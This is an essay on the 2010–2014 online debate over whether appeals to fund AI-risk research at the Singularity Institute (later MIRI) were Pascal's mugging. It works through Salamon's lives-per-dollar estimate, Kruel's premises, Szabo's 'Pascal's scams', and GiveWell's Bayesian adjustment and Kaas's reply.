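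Even so, his 1% would make a strong case for donating. One percent of seven billion is 70 million lives, and saving that many at VillageReach's $1,000 each would cost $70 billion. Research that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be a better buy if it cost less than that. His objection must therefore depend on the possibility that the true figure is far below 1%. When a commenter called Rain argued that discussing the subject required very large numbers, Steinhardt answered that this did not make people any better at reasoning about tiny probabilities multiplied by large numbers.

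Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, disagreed about the starting point. He could imagine many worlds in which a small amount of money has an apparently disproportionate effect, and they did not seem so unlikely to him. He accepted that there are good reasons to distrust claims of unusual effectiveness, but wanted people to spell them out and see how strongly they applied to this case. He also doubted that Steinhardt could be 97% sure that humanity had so little control over its future, and thought that even on the pessimistic view there was enough to gain that the question deserved serious thought. He said none of this was an argument for supporting the Singularity Institute in particular.

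In his last remark, Christiano concedes most of what a fundraiser would need. He and Nesov had good answers to the claim that a rough estimate can be ignored, but neither had shown that this estimate was about right. Steinhardt's first reason had a more lasting influence on the debate, because GiveWell was then working out how much a rough estimate should change the mind of someone who starts out skeptical.

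### Two other estimates

At a summer training camp in 2011, participants spent an evening estimating how cheaply they could reduce the risk from AI. One of them, under the name jimrandomh, wrote up the result in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. The model assumes that a randomly chosen AI researcher will have the key insight, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The way to lower the risk is then to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously, which good papers in the right journals might do.

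The post assumes that the risk from AI is 10% and that 100 good papers would persuade 30% of researchers who currently don't take safety seriously. It prices a paper at $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The 100 papers would cost $10 million and lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3, or three percentage points. Dividing 0.03 by 10 million gives a reduction of 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per dollar, which matches the post's figure. The post then multiplies this by seven billion people and gets "a little over two" lives per dollar, but the correct product is 21.

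The slip made the estimate look more cautious than Salamon's, although the model's answer was more than twice hers. It also affects the post's own test of the estimate. The author, suspicious of such a large number, looked for mistakes but concluded that AI safety would be an extraordinarily good deal unless the estimate was divided by a further 1,000. At two lives per dollar, that penalty raises the cost of saving a life to about $500, within the range then quoted for the best charities. At 21 lives per dollar, it raises the cost to only about $48, and the penalty would have to be closer to 10,000 to have the same effect.

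Yudkowsky thought the model had a more basic fault. Convincing a researcher to care about safety would not teach them how to build a Friendly AI, which might need a completely different design. At most, persuasion could probably get the researcher to give up a brilliant idea and start over, or retire. The next researcher would then destroy the world a little later, and if someone persuaded that one too, there would be a third. He compared this to dealing through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. Persuasion would gain only a little time, and he wrote that if it were enough by itself, he would put nearly all his effort into public relations and academia.

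Other commenters pointed out that careless projects are likely to move faster than careful ones, so the first researcher to succeed is not a random choice. One replied to Yudkowsky that persuaded academics might start working on Friendly AI themselves as well as slowing down, and that universities had far more clever people than the institute would ever employ. The author accepted that the model overestimated the effect, but not by "whole orders of magnitude". Another participant clarified that a couple of people at the camp had drafted the model and that the institute did not endorse it.

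If Yudkowsky was right, the error could easily be larger than the author allowed. The model assumes that persuading a researcher makes that researcher's AI safe. If only one persuaded researcher in a hundred succeeds, the estimate falls from 21 lives to 0.21. Like Salamon's estimate, though, this one counts only people now alive and starts from a 10% risk, and the doubtful part is what the money accomplishes.

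In a 2010 discussion on Less Wrong, a user called Larks calculated that giving $1 a year to the institute would save an expected 10<sup>18</sup> lives, more than 100 million times the number of people on Earth. He counted the people who might live if humanity colonized the universe. To be conservative, he set the probability of human-level AI at one in a billion. Somebody objected that made-up numbers can produce any result. The reply was that Larks had deliberately chosen numbers far less favorable than those he believed.

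This defense works for an ordinary estimate but not for one based on astronomical stakes. Salamon put the chance of AI at 80%, about 800 million times higher than Larks did, and still arrived at a figure about 10<sup>17</sup> times smaller than Larks's. Lowering a probability to something absurd concedes nothing when the stakes are this large, because the result doesn't depend on it.

A critic in the thread said that cautious numbers did not help if every structural assumption favored the conclusion. Larks had given a life a hundred generations away the same weight as a present one and had left out the cost of colonizing space. The critic also said that Larks's idea of saving a life was so broad that causing births would count as saving lives even if the infants were then killed.

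Discounting future lives, as economists discount future money, reduces the total less than one might expect. Another commenter calculated that if all the lives were 300 years in the future, a discount of 5% a year would divide their number by 1.05<sup>300</sup>, or about 2.3 million. That leaves more than 400 billion lives per dollar. Reducing the estimate to one life per dollar would require a rate of nearly 15%, and even a 5% rate gives the next generation only about a quarter of the weight of the present one.

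Someone else told a story in which the institute distracts conscientious researchers with moral questions, so an unscrupulous Korean corporation beats them to building AI, and the donor should have given to VillageReach instead. The story was a joke, but it raises the many-gods objection again, which is a real difficulty for Larks. He would have to show that a dollar is more likely to save 10<sup>18</sup> lives than to cause the loss of that many, and nobody can measure either chance. A commenter wrote that this was "just Pascal's mugging again", and of the three estimates, only this one fits the name.

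### Kruel's quotation and the withdrawal

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had criticized the institute for years, published a list of numbers connected with it. He credited Salamon with the claim that each dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saves eight lives. By then the institute had changed its name, and Salamon had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught courses on clear thinking. People on Less Wrong then argued about whether Kruel had quoted her fairly.

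Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that Kruel had left out important context, above all her warning not to trust the calculation too much. But he also quoted her next remark, about the bargain being robust, and said he definitely disagreed with it. He did not think the estimate was "anywhere near that robust". Asked whether this was the institute's official position, he said the institute, like a university laboratory, didn't have official positions on research questions.

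Salamon agreed with him. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower than before, "though still high".

One of the institute's defenders accused Kruel of misrepresenting Salamon, saying that she had not been talking about donations to the institute, had surrounded the number with disclaimers, and had since retracted it. The first accusation has some merit. Her words at that point were "Per $100 of funding", and a total of $60–70 million was far more than the institute's budget. But she ended the talk by asking the audience to fund the institute, and in 2011 its president had agreed with a calculation that treated the money as funding for the institute. Kruel's wording differed from Salamon's but matched how donors and staff had understood her.

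A critic responded to the disclaimers by pointing out that Salamon's slide had made the same claim, so it was hardly a casual aside. Salamon made her retraction only after Kruel's post appeared. She withdrew her confidence in the calculation but still thought that donations did a great deal of good.

Another critic objected more to the method than to the exact number. He called it a travesty of a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from several guesses) and said Salamon had pulled figures out of thin air and multiplied them to get a self-serving result. He asked whether this was what her center taught for $1,000 a day.

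Estimates of what other charities needed to save a life had also proved unreliable. A commenter recalled that in 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer had said that $200 could save a life, and that many people repeated this before it turned out to be completely wrong. Later estimates ranged from hundreds of dollars to $1,600, GiveWell's figure for the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets. GiveWell expected that figure to rise, and it did. These estimates were several times too low even though they concerned vaccines, nets and pills, whose effects researchers can measure, while Salamon's estimate concerned an event that had never happened.

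Someone asked her for a new figure, however rough, and gave "between $1 and $50 per life saved" as an example. At $50 per life, a donation would save 1/400 as many lives as she had said in 2009, but still more than 30 times as many as the same donation spent on mosquito nets at $1,600 per life saved.

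## 2010–2012: Critics on forums and blogs turn the estimate into an accusation

Between 2010 and 2012, several critics on Less Wrong and on their own blogs compared the institute's appeals to Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging, but they meant different things by it. Some thought the chance of success was tiny, others thought nobody could estimate it, and one accepted the astronomical stakes but did not trust the institute. A high estimate of the danger answers only the first complaint.

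### Transparency and evidence

In August 2010 the Less Wrong user multifoliaterose published *Transparency and Accountability*. He believed in multiplying values by probabilities, and he considered lowering existential risk ultimately more important than aid to poor countries. But he did not think the institute had shown that it was a credible charity for that purpose. He argued that people fool themselves more easily than they fool others, so a charity should let outsiders check its work, and donors should assume the worst about one that doesn't. He took this rule from a guest post by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds donations until the donor picks a charity, and to wait for a better organization.

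At first he had recommended VillageReach and a tuberculosis charity instead. A commenter found this advice baffling for people who believed the stakes were astronomical. The commenter argued that if the institute was making extinction more likely, burning the money would be better than giving it to the institute, but if it was making extinction less likely, a health charity could compete only through a slight, indirect effect on the same risk. The author agreed and deleted the recommendation.

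Yudkowsky replied that the worst case was not the one to bet on, and that his critic had not said how much transparency would be enough. Another commenter compared the institute to the Manhattan Project, whose value nobody could have measured in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. One of the institute's representatives admitted that GiveWell had no objective way to evaluate work on existential risk, and that the institute had no direct way either. That difficulty is a fair excuse for having no final results. But the Manhattan Project achieved a controlled chain reaction more than two years before it had a bomb, and a donor could reasonably ask the institute for a similar intermediate result.

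The author promised the institute $2,000 if it earned two stars from GiveWell within a year, and in 2014 he added a note saying his criticisms no longer applied to it. He evidently thought the institute could resolve his objection by changing how it worked. Better records would not rebut a charge of Pascal's mugging, and his objection would have been just as strong if the institute had claimed a 50% chance of saving the world.

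Alexander Kruel, who posted on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, asked in 2010 how anyone could check the institute's argument, which seemed to him to stack hypotheses on other, untested hypotheses. He wrote that if somebody told him a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would want to know where the number came from. Yudkowsky told him to include his doubts in the probability and then give to whatever had the highest expected value. He said suspending judgment was not realistic, because a donor has to do something with the money. Kruel was not satisfied, and they never settled whether a lower probability can express everything wrong with a poorly supported estimate.

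### Kruel's nine premises

Kruel's fullest statement was *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), posted that March. It lists nine premises that he thought must all be true for the institute to be a worthwhile charity. The first five concern the danger. Fast self-improvement by an AI must be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, it must be the default result of building a general AI, and people must develop such an AI quickly. Using "FOOM", Less Wrong slang for an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent, he wrote

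P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5),

where ∧ means "and". The other four concern the charity, and he considered them on the assumption that the first five are true. The institute must be able to solve the problem of Friendly AI, it must not increase the risk from AI, it must not bring about something even worse, and it must make sense to support it now.

Even if each of the nine premises is plausible, all nine together can be unlikely. Kruel did not put numbers on the premises, but if each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13%. At 50% each, the chance is one in 512.

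Some of his support for the separate steps was good. He used an antimatter bomb to show that something can be physically possible but not feasible. Half a gram of antimatter would match the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but producing that much would take two billion years. He also gave Pascal's mugging as a reason to think Friendly AI was hard, since builders who cannot solve the puzzle will have to rely on a hack based on human intuition.

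One of his arguments does not depend on small probabilities. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping people out and some other danger has a 10% chance. If the AI problem is at most one-sixth as likely to be solved as the other, work on the other danger is at least as valuable, because 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. So a donor who is sure that AI is the greatest danger may still have good reason to give elsewhere.

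Gwern Branwen, a writer and regular commenter who posts as gwern, replied that Kruel had not shown all the premises to be necessary. If disaster could happen even though one of them was false, multiplying their probabilities gives at best a lower bound. For example, an AI might become dangerous without improving itself quickly. If the route Kruel described has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and three other independent routes each have the same chance, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. Someone who divides a single route into many "and" steps and leaves out the "or" routes will get an estimate that is too low, though relying on one vivid story of disaster may also make an estimate too high.

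Gwern also found that Kruel had counted some probabilities twice. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible, so the first three premises amount to one. Merging them leaves seven premises instead of nine, which at 80% each raises the product from 13% to 21%. Kruel admitted that he had been "simply wrong there".

Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint about estimates of whether cryonics will work. He said people list everything that has to go right but leave out the alternatives, such as a new company rescuing frozen patients abandoned by a bankrupt one. The warning is sound, but someone still has to find the alternatives and estimate their probabilities. The objection is also weaker against Kruel's four premises about the charity, because even if AI could cause a disaster in many ways, a donation to the institute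 helps only if the institute does something useful.

Two of those four have a different problem. If the institute increases the danger, a donation to it does harm, but Kruel's formula treats this case like any other failure, so his list understates his worry.

Kruel gave a better version of his objection in the discussion below the post. Another commenter guessed that, if nobody did much to prevent it, unfriendly AI had perhaps a 50% chance of destroying or seriously damaging civilization within a few centuries. The commenter said that if an asteroid were approaching with the same odds, or even 10%, they would be shaking people and asking why nobody was building deflectors. Kruel agreed that a 50% chance would justify spending a large part of the world's resources on the problem. But he objected to starting from a conjecture without evidence, calling it 50% because nobody could say either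 way, and then pointing to the enormous stakes. He said that method would lead people to prefer whatever story had the highest payoff over theories with evidence behind them.

He thought the institute's supporters used all the logical implications of AI risk to "blow up its expected utility". He would not have objected if they had said only that AI might be dangerous and that people should study the question carefully. He also said he could not calculate whether his own money would make any difference, since he did not even know whether he should have a scan for brain aneurysms.

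This objection is harder to answer than the nine premises because it requires only that the probability be unreliable. But it is hard to reconcile with them, because if nobody has any basis for estimating the separate steps, nobody can multiply the estimates and conclude that the institute is probably a bad choice. Kruel had more reason to say that the value of a donation was unknown than that it was low.

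He also pointed to disagreement among people who knew the institute's arguments. In a survey of Less Wrong readers, 38.5% said they had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's main series of essays, but only 16.5% named unfriendly AI as the most fearsome existential risk. One commenter answered that Friendly AI would also protect people from most other causes of extinction, so a person could support the work without ranking AI first. The survey shows that many well-informed readers were unconvinced by the strongest claims about AI, though it included no question about what a donation would achieve.

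### One term of a sum

Dmytry Lavrov's essay *All heil the Robot Jesus*, from about 2012, is mostly mockery, but it contains a serious objection to the claim that a dollar saves eight lives. An expected value is a sum over possible consequences, and Lavrov argued that the claim comes from calculating one part of that sum and calling it an estimate of the whole. A real estimate would need a large and representative sample of the possible consequences, including the harmful ones. For instance, the institute might annoy the editors of important journals and so make it harder for others to publish research on safety.

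His simplest example is a butterfly whose every flap has a 1% chance of eventually causing hurricanes that kill 800 people. By this calculation, discouraging a flap saves 0.01 × 800 = 8 lives. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the chance that the butterfly will cause the hurricanes by sitting still.

In a more elaborate example, programmers build a Friendly AI, but a typing mistake reverses the sign of its goal, so the machine maximizes human suffering. Miserable people might need far fewer resources than happy ones, so Lavrov supposed that the machine could support a billion or a trillion times as many of them. If the bad outcome is a trillion times as large as the good one, the project breaks even only if the chance of the mistake is about one in a trillion. Lavrov told readers to ignore this calculation too. He had invented a frightening scenario and done the multiplication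 to show that anybody could get a negative answer.

Lavrov's objection depends on whether the terms left out of a calculation are about as large as the ones included, and whether anyone can tell if they would raise or lower the result. It does not require a small probability. The butterfly calculation would be just as meaningless with 50% in place of 1%.

But if every incomplete sum were worthless, nobody could evaluate an ordinary charity either. In the 2010 discussion of *Transparency and Accountability*, a commenter noted that a child saved from disease might grow up to make a great scientific discovery or help keep the peace. GiveWell did not count such effects when it estimated VillageReach's cost per life saved. Donors accept estimates like GiveWell's because people can measure the main effect and have no particular reason to expect the remote effects to be bad. The butterfly has no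 such main effect, since nobody has more reason to fear its flapping than its sitting still.

AI safety research falls somewhere in between. People who study a danger in order to prevent it are more likely to reduce it than people who act at random, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But they could also speed up the building of dangerous AI, as Kruel feared, and in 2012 researchers had no measurements to show which effect was larger. Yudkowsky advised Kruel that a donor must judge anyway. That is a reason to make the best estimate one can, but the estimate has to include the possible harm as well as the benefit.

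### Szabo's "Pascal's scams"

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, published *Pascal's Scams* on his blog in July 2012. He used the phrase for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a Less Wrong post about the essay, he confirmed in his comments that he meant believers in the singularity, including Robin Hanson. Elsewhere he had written that skeptics had no obligation to disprove a half-plausible story of catastrophe or to pay to prevent the catastrophe.

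In a passage quoted in *Probability* (2013), Szabo begins with a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which is worth up to $1 million of effort. This reasoning makes sense for a lottery, whose odds people know. Outside lotteries, he wrote, a low estimate usually means that the evidence is poor, and nobody can then tell one in 1,000 from one in a billion. At one in a billion, the same prize is worth one dollar. Szabo borrowed the term "low-weight probabilities" from the mathematician and philosopher James Franklin for estimates that a little more evidence could change drastically.

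He added that new evidence is as likely to divide such a probability by some factor as to multiply it by that factor. Taken literally, this supports the people he was criticizing. Suppose the estimate is one in 1,000 and the next piece of evidence is equally likely to multiply or divide it by 100. The estimate will then become either one in ten or one in 100,000. The average of those is about 5%, so a consistent person would have to raise the estimate to 5% at once. For one in 1,000 to be the right estimate now, the evidence must be 100 times as likely to lower it as to raise it. Being unsure of a probability is therefore not, by itself, a reason to reduce it.

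Szabo gave a better reason in a parenthesis, saying that human imagination and bias make a decrease more likely. If people who picture a disaster in detail tend to overestimate its chances, a donor should lower their estimates. That correction applies to estimates of both 50% and 1 in 1,000, though its size depends on how strong the bias is.

His other main point was a version of the many-gods objection, that the same reasoning fits any number of threats. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, *Pascal's Scams* (2025), one reader gave the example of alien invasion and thought that anyone who applied the reasoning consistently would be paralyzed. The commenter who mentioned the child saved from disease had made much the same argument in 2010. The economist David Friedman later gave an example from climate policy in *Low Probability Gambles*, that global warming might be all that is preventing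 the next ice age, which could bury London and Chicago under half a mile of ice.

This argument does depend on small probabilities. At most ten dangers can each have a 10% chance of being the one that ends humanity, but a million can each have a one-in-a-million chance. Endless rival dangers are a problem for someone whose 10% estimate rests only on a plausible story, but not for someone with good evidence. Other people can tell equally plausible stories about other dangers, and once more than ten dangers are each given a 10% chance, at least one of the estimates must be too high.

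Yudkowsky had replied in 2007 that opposite possibilities would have to cancel exactly. That argument works against someone who claims the expected value is zero, but not against someone who says nobody knows whether it is positive or negative. In the 2010 discussion, the institute's representative gave a more practical answer, calling unfriendly AI the largest known existential risk and Friendly AI the most complete solution.

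The first commenter to respond to Szabo on Less Wrong said that he had badly misrepresented the institute, and that its staff rejected Pascalian arguments and called the risks quite probable. A critic answered that the institute's work would also have to be likely to avert those risks. A defender replied that people know why perpetual motion machines fail but have no comparable reason to think Friendly AI is impossible or extremely difficult.

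Another defender proposed a narrower meaning for "Pascalian". A bet is Pascalian if a person's whole understanding of the world rules out the outcome, and they give it a tiny probability only in case that understanding is wrong. The defender's example was belief in heaven and hell. By this standard, a long shot at Friendly AI is not Pascalian, because the person betting on it can explain how it might succeed.

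The critics then asked what the institute would add. One argued that a donation matters only if the institute succeeds where every other capable group would have failed. A supporter said that no other group seemed to care about this danger. Somebody replied that this was no evidence that the institute would do better with more money, and proposed comparing the odds of a hostile AI if the institute had little funding with the odds if it had a lot.

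## 2010–2014: GiveWell's objection to rough estimates, and the replies

In 2011 Karnofsky analyzed mathematically how a donor should allow for weak evidence, a question that Kruel and Yudkowsky had left open. He argued that a rough estimate should barely change what a donor already believes about charities, and that under some assumptions a donation should look worse the more good someone claims it will do.

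### Probabilities without a basis

Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

When readers pressed him that August, he said he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used "Pascal's mugging" for a case where he knew only that the probability seemed very low, and where the only support was a story somebody had told him. He said that nobody can think precisely enough to give such a story a probability low enough to justify ignoring it, but that acting on it would still be foolish. This differs from the problem in Yudkowsky's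 original thought experiment, where the AI has a definite probability but that probability is not small enough.

Karnofsky also disliked how little the arguments for existential risk charities depended on facts. He thought most of them would sound equally good regardless of what the world was like or who was doing the work.

Beckstead, who had defended small probabilities with the example of voting, answered that people can often set a minimum probability without knowing the exact one. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he put the chance at one in 1,000 or better, so he would accept a bet at those odds. He thought a donor could do the same for the dangers. Karnofsky still would not set a minimum for the institute, but he agreed that somebody who gave it more than a 0.01% chance of success should reach a different conclusion from his. Beckstead's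 method works better for estimating the danger, which many people could study, than for estimating the usefulness of one small charity.

### The Bayesian adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 18, 2011), Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the result as the value of a gift. Such donors often admit the estimate is unreliable but say it is unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that even an unbiased estimate needs correcting. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the better bet, because three perfect reviews could easily be luck. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity advice group Giving What We Can, gave another example in the comments. If somebody scores 150 on an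 IQ test, we should expect a lower score next time, since the average is 100 and luck probably helped the first time.

The website BeerAdvocate corrected for luck by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review then scores (5 + 10 × 3.66) / 11, or about 3.8, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

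Charities do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out a more general formula. It starts from a prior, which is what the donor believes about how much good charities do before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely charities differ. Suppose also that the estimate *E* has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The adjusted value is then

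(*m*/*σ*² + *E*/*s*²) / (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with less weight on the more uncertain of the two. Karnofsky set the prior mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, which reduces the formula to *E*/(1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 then becomes 5 if its error is 1, and 10/101, or about 0.1, if its error is 10.

To represent Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky supposed that the error is as large as the estimate. Somebody claims that an action is worth *X*, but the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*. The adjusted value is then

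*X*/(1 + *X*²).

This equals 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and about 0.01 when *X* is 100. Above *X* = 1, a larger claim makes the action look worse. Karnofsky thought this agreed with common sense, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

Karnofsky also used the formula against donors who thought they had already been cautious. Such a donor might assume a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless, and therefore divide it by 10,000. If *X* is a million, that still leaves a value of 100, whereas his formula gives about 0.000001.

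The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If *s* stays at 10, the adjusted value is *E*/101, which keeps rising as *E* rises. It is reasonable to expect a mugger's error to grow, because he has no evidence for any of his numbers. But the assumption gives strange results in other cases. Suppose two projects have the same very uncertain chance of preventing a disaster, but one disaster would kill a thousand people and the other a million. If both estimates are well above 1 on Karnofsky's scale, the formula gives a lower value to preventing the larger disaster, although the donor knows the death tolls and is equally unsure of both projects' chances.

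More evidence can offset the adjustment. If *n* independent estimates agree on *X* and each has an error of *X*, the adjusted value is *nX*/(*n* + *X*²). For *X* = 10, a single estimate gives 0.1 and a hundred give 5. Karnofsky developed this point in a second post from 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. This is why GiveWell preferred a charity with good evidence to one with a higher but less certain estimate. He also worried that if donors simply gave to the charity with the highest estimate, charities would have a strong incentive to hide details that might lower theirs.

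Karnofsky did not expect donors to use the formula directly. He said he could not usefully state his own prior for charities, and that his intuition drew on more information than he could write down. He admitted that relying on intuition could be an excuse for believing what one wants. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He assumed that a charity that saves a life for $100 is among the best 5%. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

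Karnofsky described himself as risk-neutral about giving and was not rejecting expected value itself, though several readers thought he was. Amodei explained that maximizing expected value can be the right goal even though writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it. He compared this to physics, where everything consists of elementary particles but scientists seldom analyze problems in terms of them. Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but did not think a bell curve was the right prior for Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky had shown in 2007 that under Solomonoff induction, the probability of a huge payoff falls much more slowly than it does under a bell curve. Karnofsky's formula avoids the mugging by assuming a prior that rules it out, so somebody who has a reason to use a different prior need not accept it.

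### "But if there's even a chance"

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on Less Wrong on May 11, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Supporters often told him that even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, the institute deserved money for its tiny chance of success. He called this argument Pascal's mugging, as he had in his interview with the staff, and referred readers to his 2011 posts.

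Karnofsky added that the institute's most prominent people rejected this argument too. He cited comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky on his earlier post, and Yudkowsky's interview with the mathematician John Baez. In his account, they thought people should donate only if they believed the institute was a strong organization with strong arguments. So he directed the Pascal's mugging charge at some of the donors, and gave separate reasons for rejecting the institute's own case.

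He doubted that anyone could design a Friendly AI safely, and he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He was also more than 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, calculates a route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. An "agent" would carry out the plan itself. He believed that the institute made AI more dangerous by encouraging people to build agents.

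Karnofsky's figures do not imply a tiny chance. If each probability were exactly 90%, there would be a 10% chance that Friendliness mattered and a 10% chance that a Friendly AI worked, or 1% for both. That would be enough to justify a large effort, as would Steinhardt's 2011 guess of 1%, although the institute could claim only part of the credit. Karnofsky's more damaging claim was that the institute's work, if it had any effect, would raise the risk of extinction. Increasing the number of lives at stake cannot answer this claim, because it makes a harmful donation worse.

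He also complained that the organization had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He thought withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. Still, he considered existential risk a promising cause and, like multifoliaterose, suggested that committed donors set money aside for a better organization.

Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about the institute's past competence. In a reply that July, he argued that an existential catastrophe was plausible within the century, and that AI was the most important danger, partly because a Friendly AI could also prevent the others. He appealed to astronomical stakes by quoting Bostrom's estimate that extinction would mean the loss of at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, but he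 also thought the danger was likely enough to take seriously.

Muehlhauser agreed that building a Friendly AI would be extremely hard, but said that not trying was worse, because people would then almost certainly build an unfriendly one. On tools, he cited Yudkowsky's answer that a planning tool would need much the same safety expertise as an agent, since it too must model the world and its user. He also listed things the institute could do more easily than a university, such as hiring people with unusual backgrounds.

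His reply gives a good reason for somebody to work on the problem. A donor also needed to know how much another dollar to the institute would help, and neither he nor Karnofsky estimated that.

### Kaas's rebuttal

In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, paid for a detailed response to the 2011 posts. Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, began with an example that favors Karnofsky. A donor is considering a charity that invents "metawidgets". The donation has a 4,999-in-10,000 chance of achieving nothing, a 5,000-in-10,000 chance of doing 1 unit of good, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing 100 units. The 1-unit outcome contributes 0.5 to the expected value, and the 100-unit outcome contributes only 0.01.

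An analysis then reports that the true figure is 100. Half the time the analysis is correct, and otherwise it gives one of the three answers at random. It is therefore four times as likely to report 100 when that is true as when it is false. The spectacular outcome's contribution to the expected value rises from one-fiftieth of the modest outcome's to four-fiftieths, which is still too small to change the donor's decision.

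Kaas accepted this reasoning but objected to how strong a prior Karnofsky needed. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 10 is about 10<sup>22</sup> times less likely than a value of 0. Kaas imagined a magical coin that always lands heads if astronomical stakes are real and people can protect them, and is otherwise fair. Most people would begin to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, but someone starting with odds of 10<sup>22</sup> to one against would need more than 70 to reach even odds.

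He also quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a charity is seven standard deviations above the median is less than one in hundreds of billions. A donor with a normal prior would have dismissed some charities that really are that good.

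Shulman's "charity doomsday argument" is that the same prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some charitable projects, such as tracking asteroids, are immensely cost-effective. A prior that almost no project can be that cost-effective therefore implies that humanity is almost certainly doomed. But nobody can learn that humanity is doomed from the fact that most charities are mediocre.

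Kaas then tried a less extreme prior, under which very effective charities are rare but not impossibly so. It assumes that every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and that the chance of saving at least *X* is (*X*/10)<sup>−1.5</sup>. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, which he took as the claim for international aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000, his figure for existential risk charities. Their payoff is 100 times larger but 1,000 times rarer, so before looking at any evidence they are worth about a tenth as much as aid. Kaas thought that ordinary investigation could make up the difference, because most of the million charities are obviously poor candidates. People overcome longer odds whenever they recognize an acquaintance in a foreign country, since one look is enough to identify someone even when the odds against meeting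 that particular person were billions to one.

This example strengthens the case for investigating AI safety, but recognizing a face is much easier than judging a research program. Kaas also used Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar. He treated it as either correct or worthless, and calculated that aid would save more of the people now alive only if the estimate had less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. His calculation leaves out the possibility that the work does harm, though he acknowledged elsewhere in the post that donors must check for it.

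His other example did rely on counting future people. Asteroid surveys had cost about $100 million and ruled out an impact that had perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity within a century. He rounded the benefit to 10,000 existing lives saved in expectation, or one for every $10,000. Aid that saved a life for $1,000 was ten times as cost-effective unless the donor also counted people who might live later.

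Kaas also warned against adjusting an estimate twice. If Salamon had already lowered her figures because they seemed too good to be true, a donor who then applied the full correction would lower them too much.

### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky replied that he had always agreed with the title. He said the adjustment defeated only a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and made no strong argument for its own impact. He and Kaas agreed that a vast possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor proves that it is a good one, and that people should give to an existential risk charity only if it makes a strong overall case. They disagreed about how strong that case must be, and probably about whether MIRI had made it.

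He denied that his prior required absurd confidence. He said the prior described how much better one action could be than another, and did not assign a probability to any particular future. Suppose a donor compares a one-in-10<sup>10</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives with a 50% chance of saving one. Besides overestimating the long shot, the donor might have underestimated the ordinary gift. A child who survives may go on to help others and slightly improve humanity's long-term prospects. If so, astronomical stakes raise the value of both gifts.

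Kaas had tried to measure one such effect, the speed at which humanity settles space. If a country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by a month, each person brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. He considered this as valuable as lowering the risk of extinction by about one part in 10<sup>18</sup>. If it costs $1,000 to save a life, a million-dollar project on existential risk would need to lower the risk by one part in 10<sup>15</sup> to match the same spending on aid. That is a very low bar, but Kaas's figure covers only speed. Saving lives might also make the world more stable or speed up dangerous technology, and he had no estimate for either effect.

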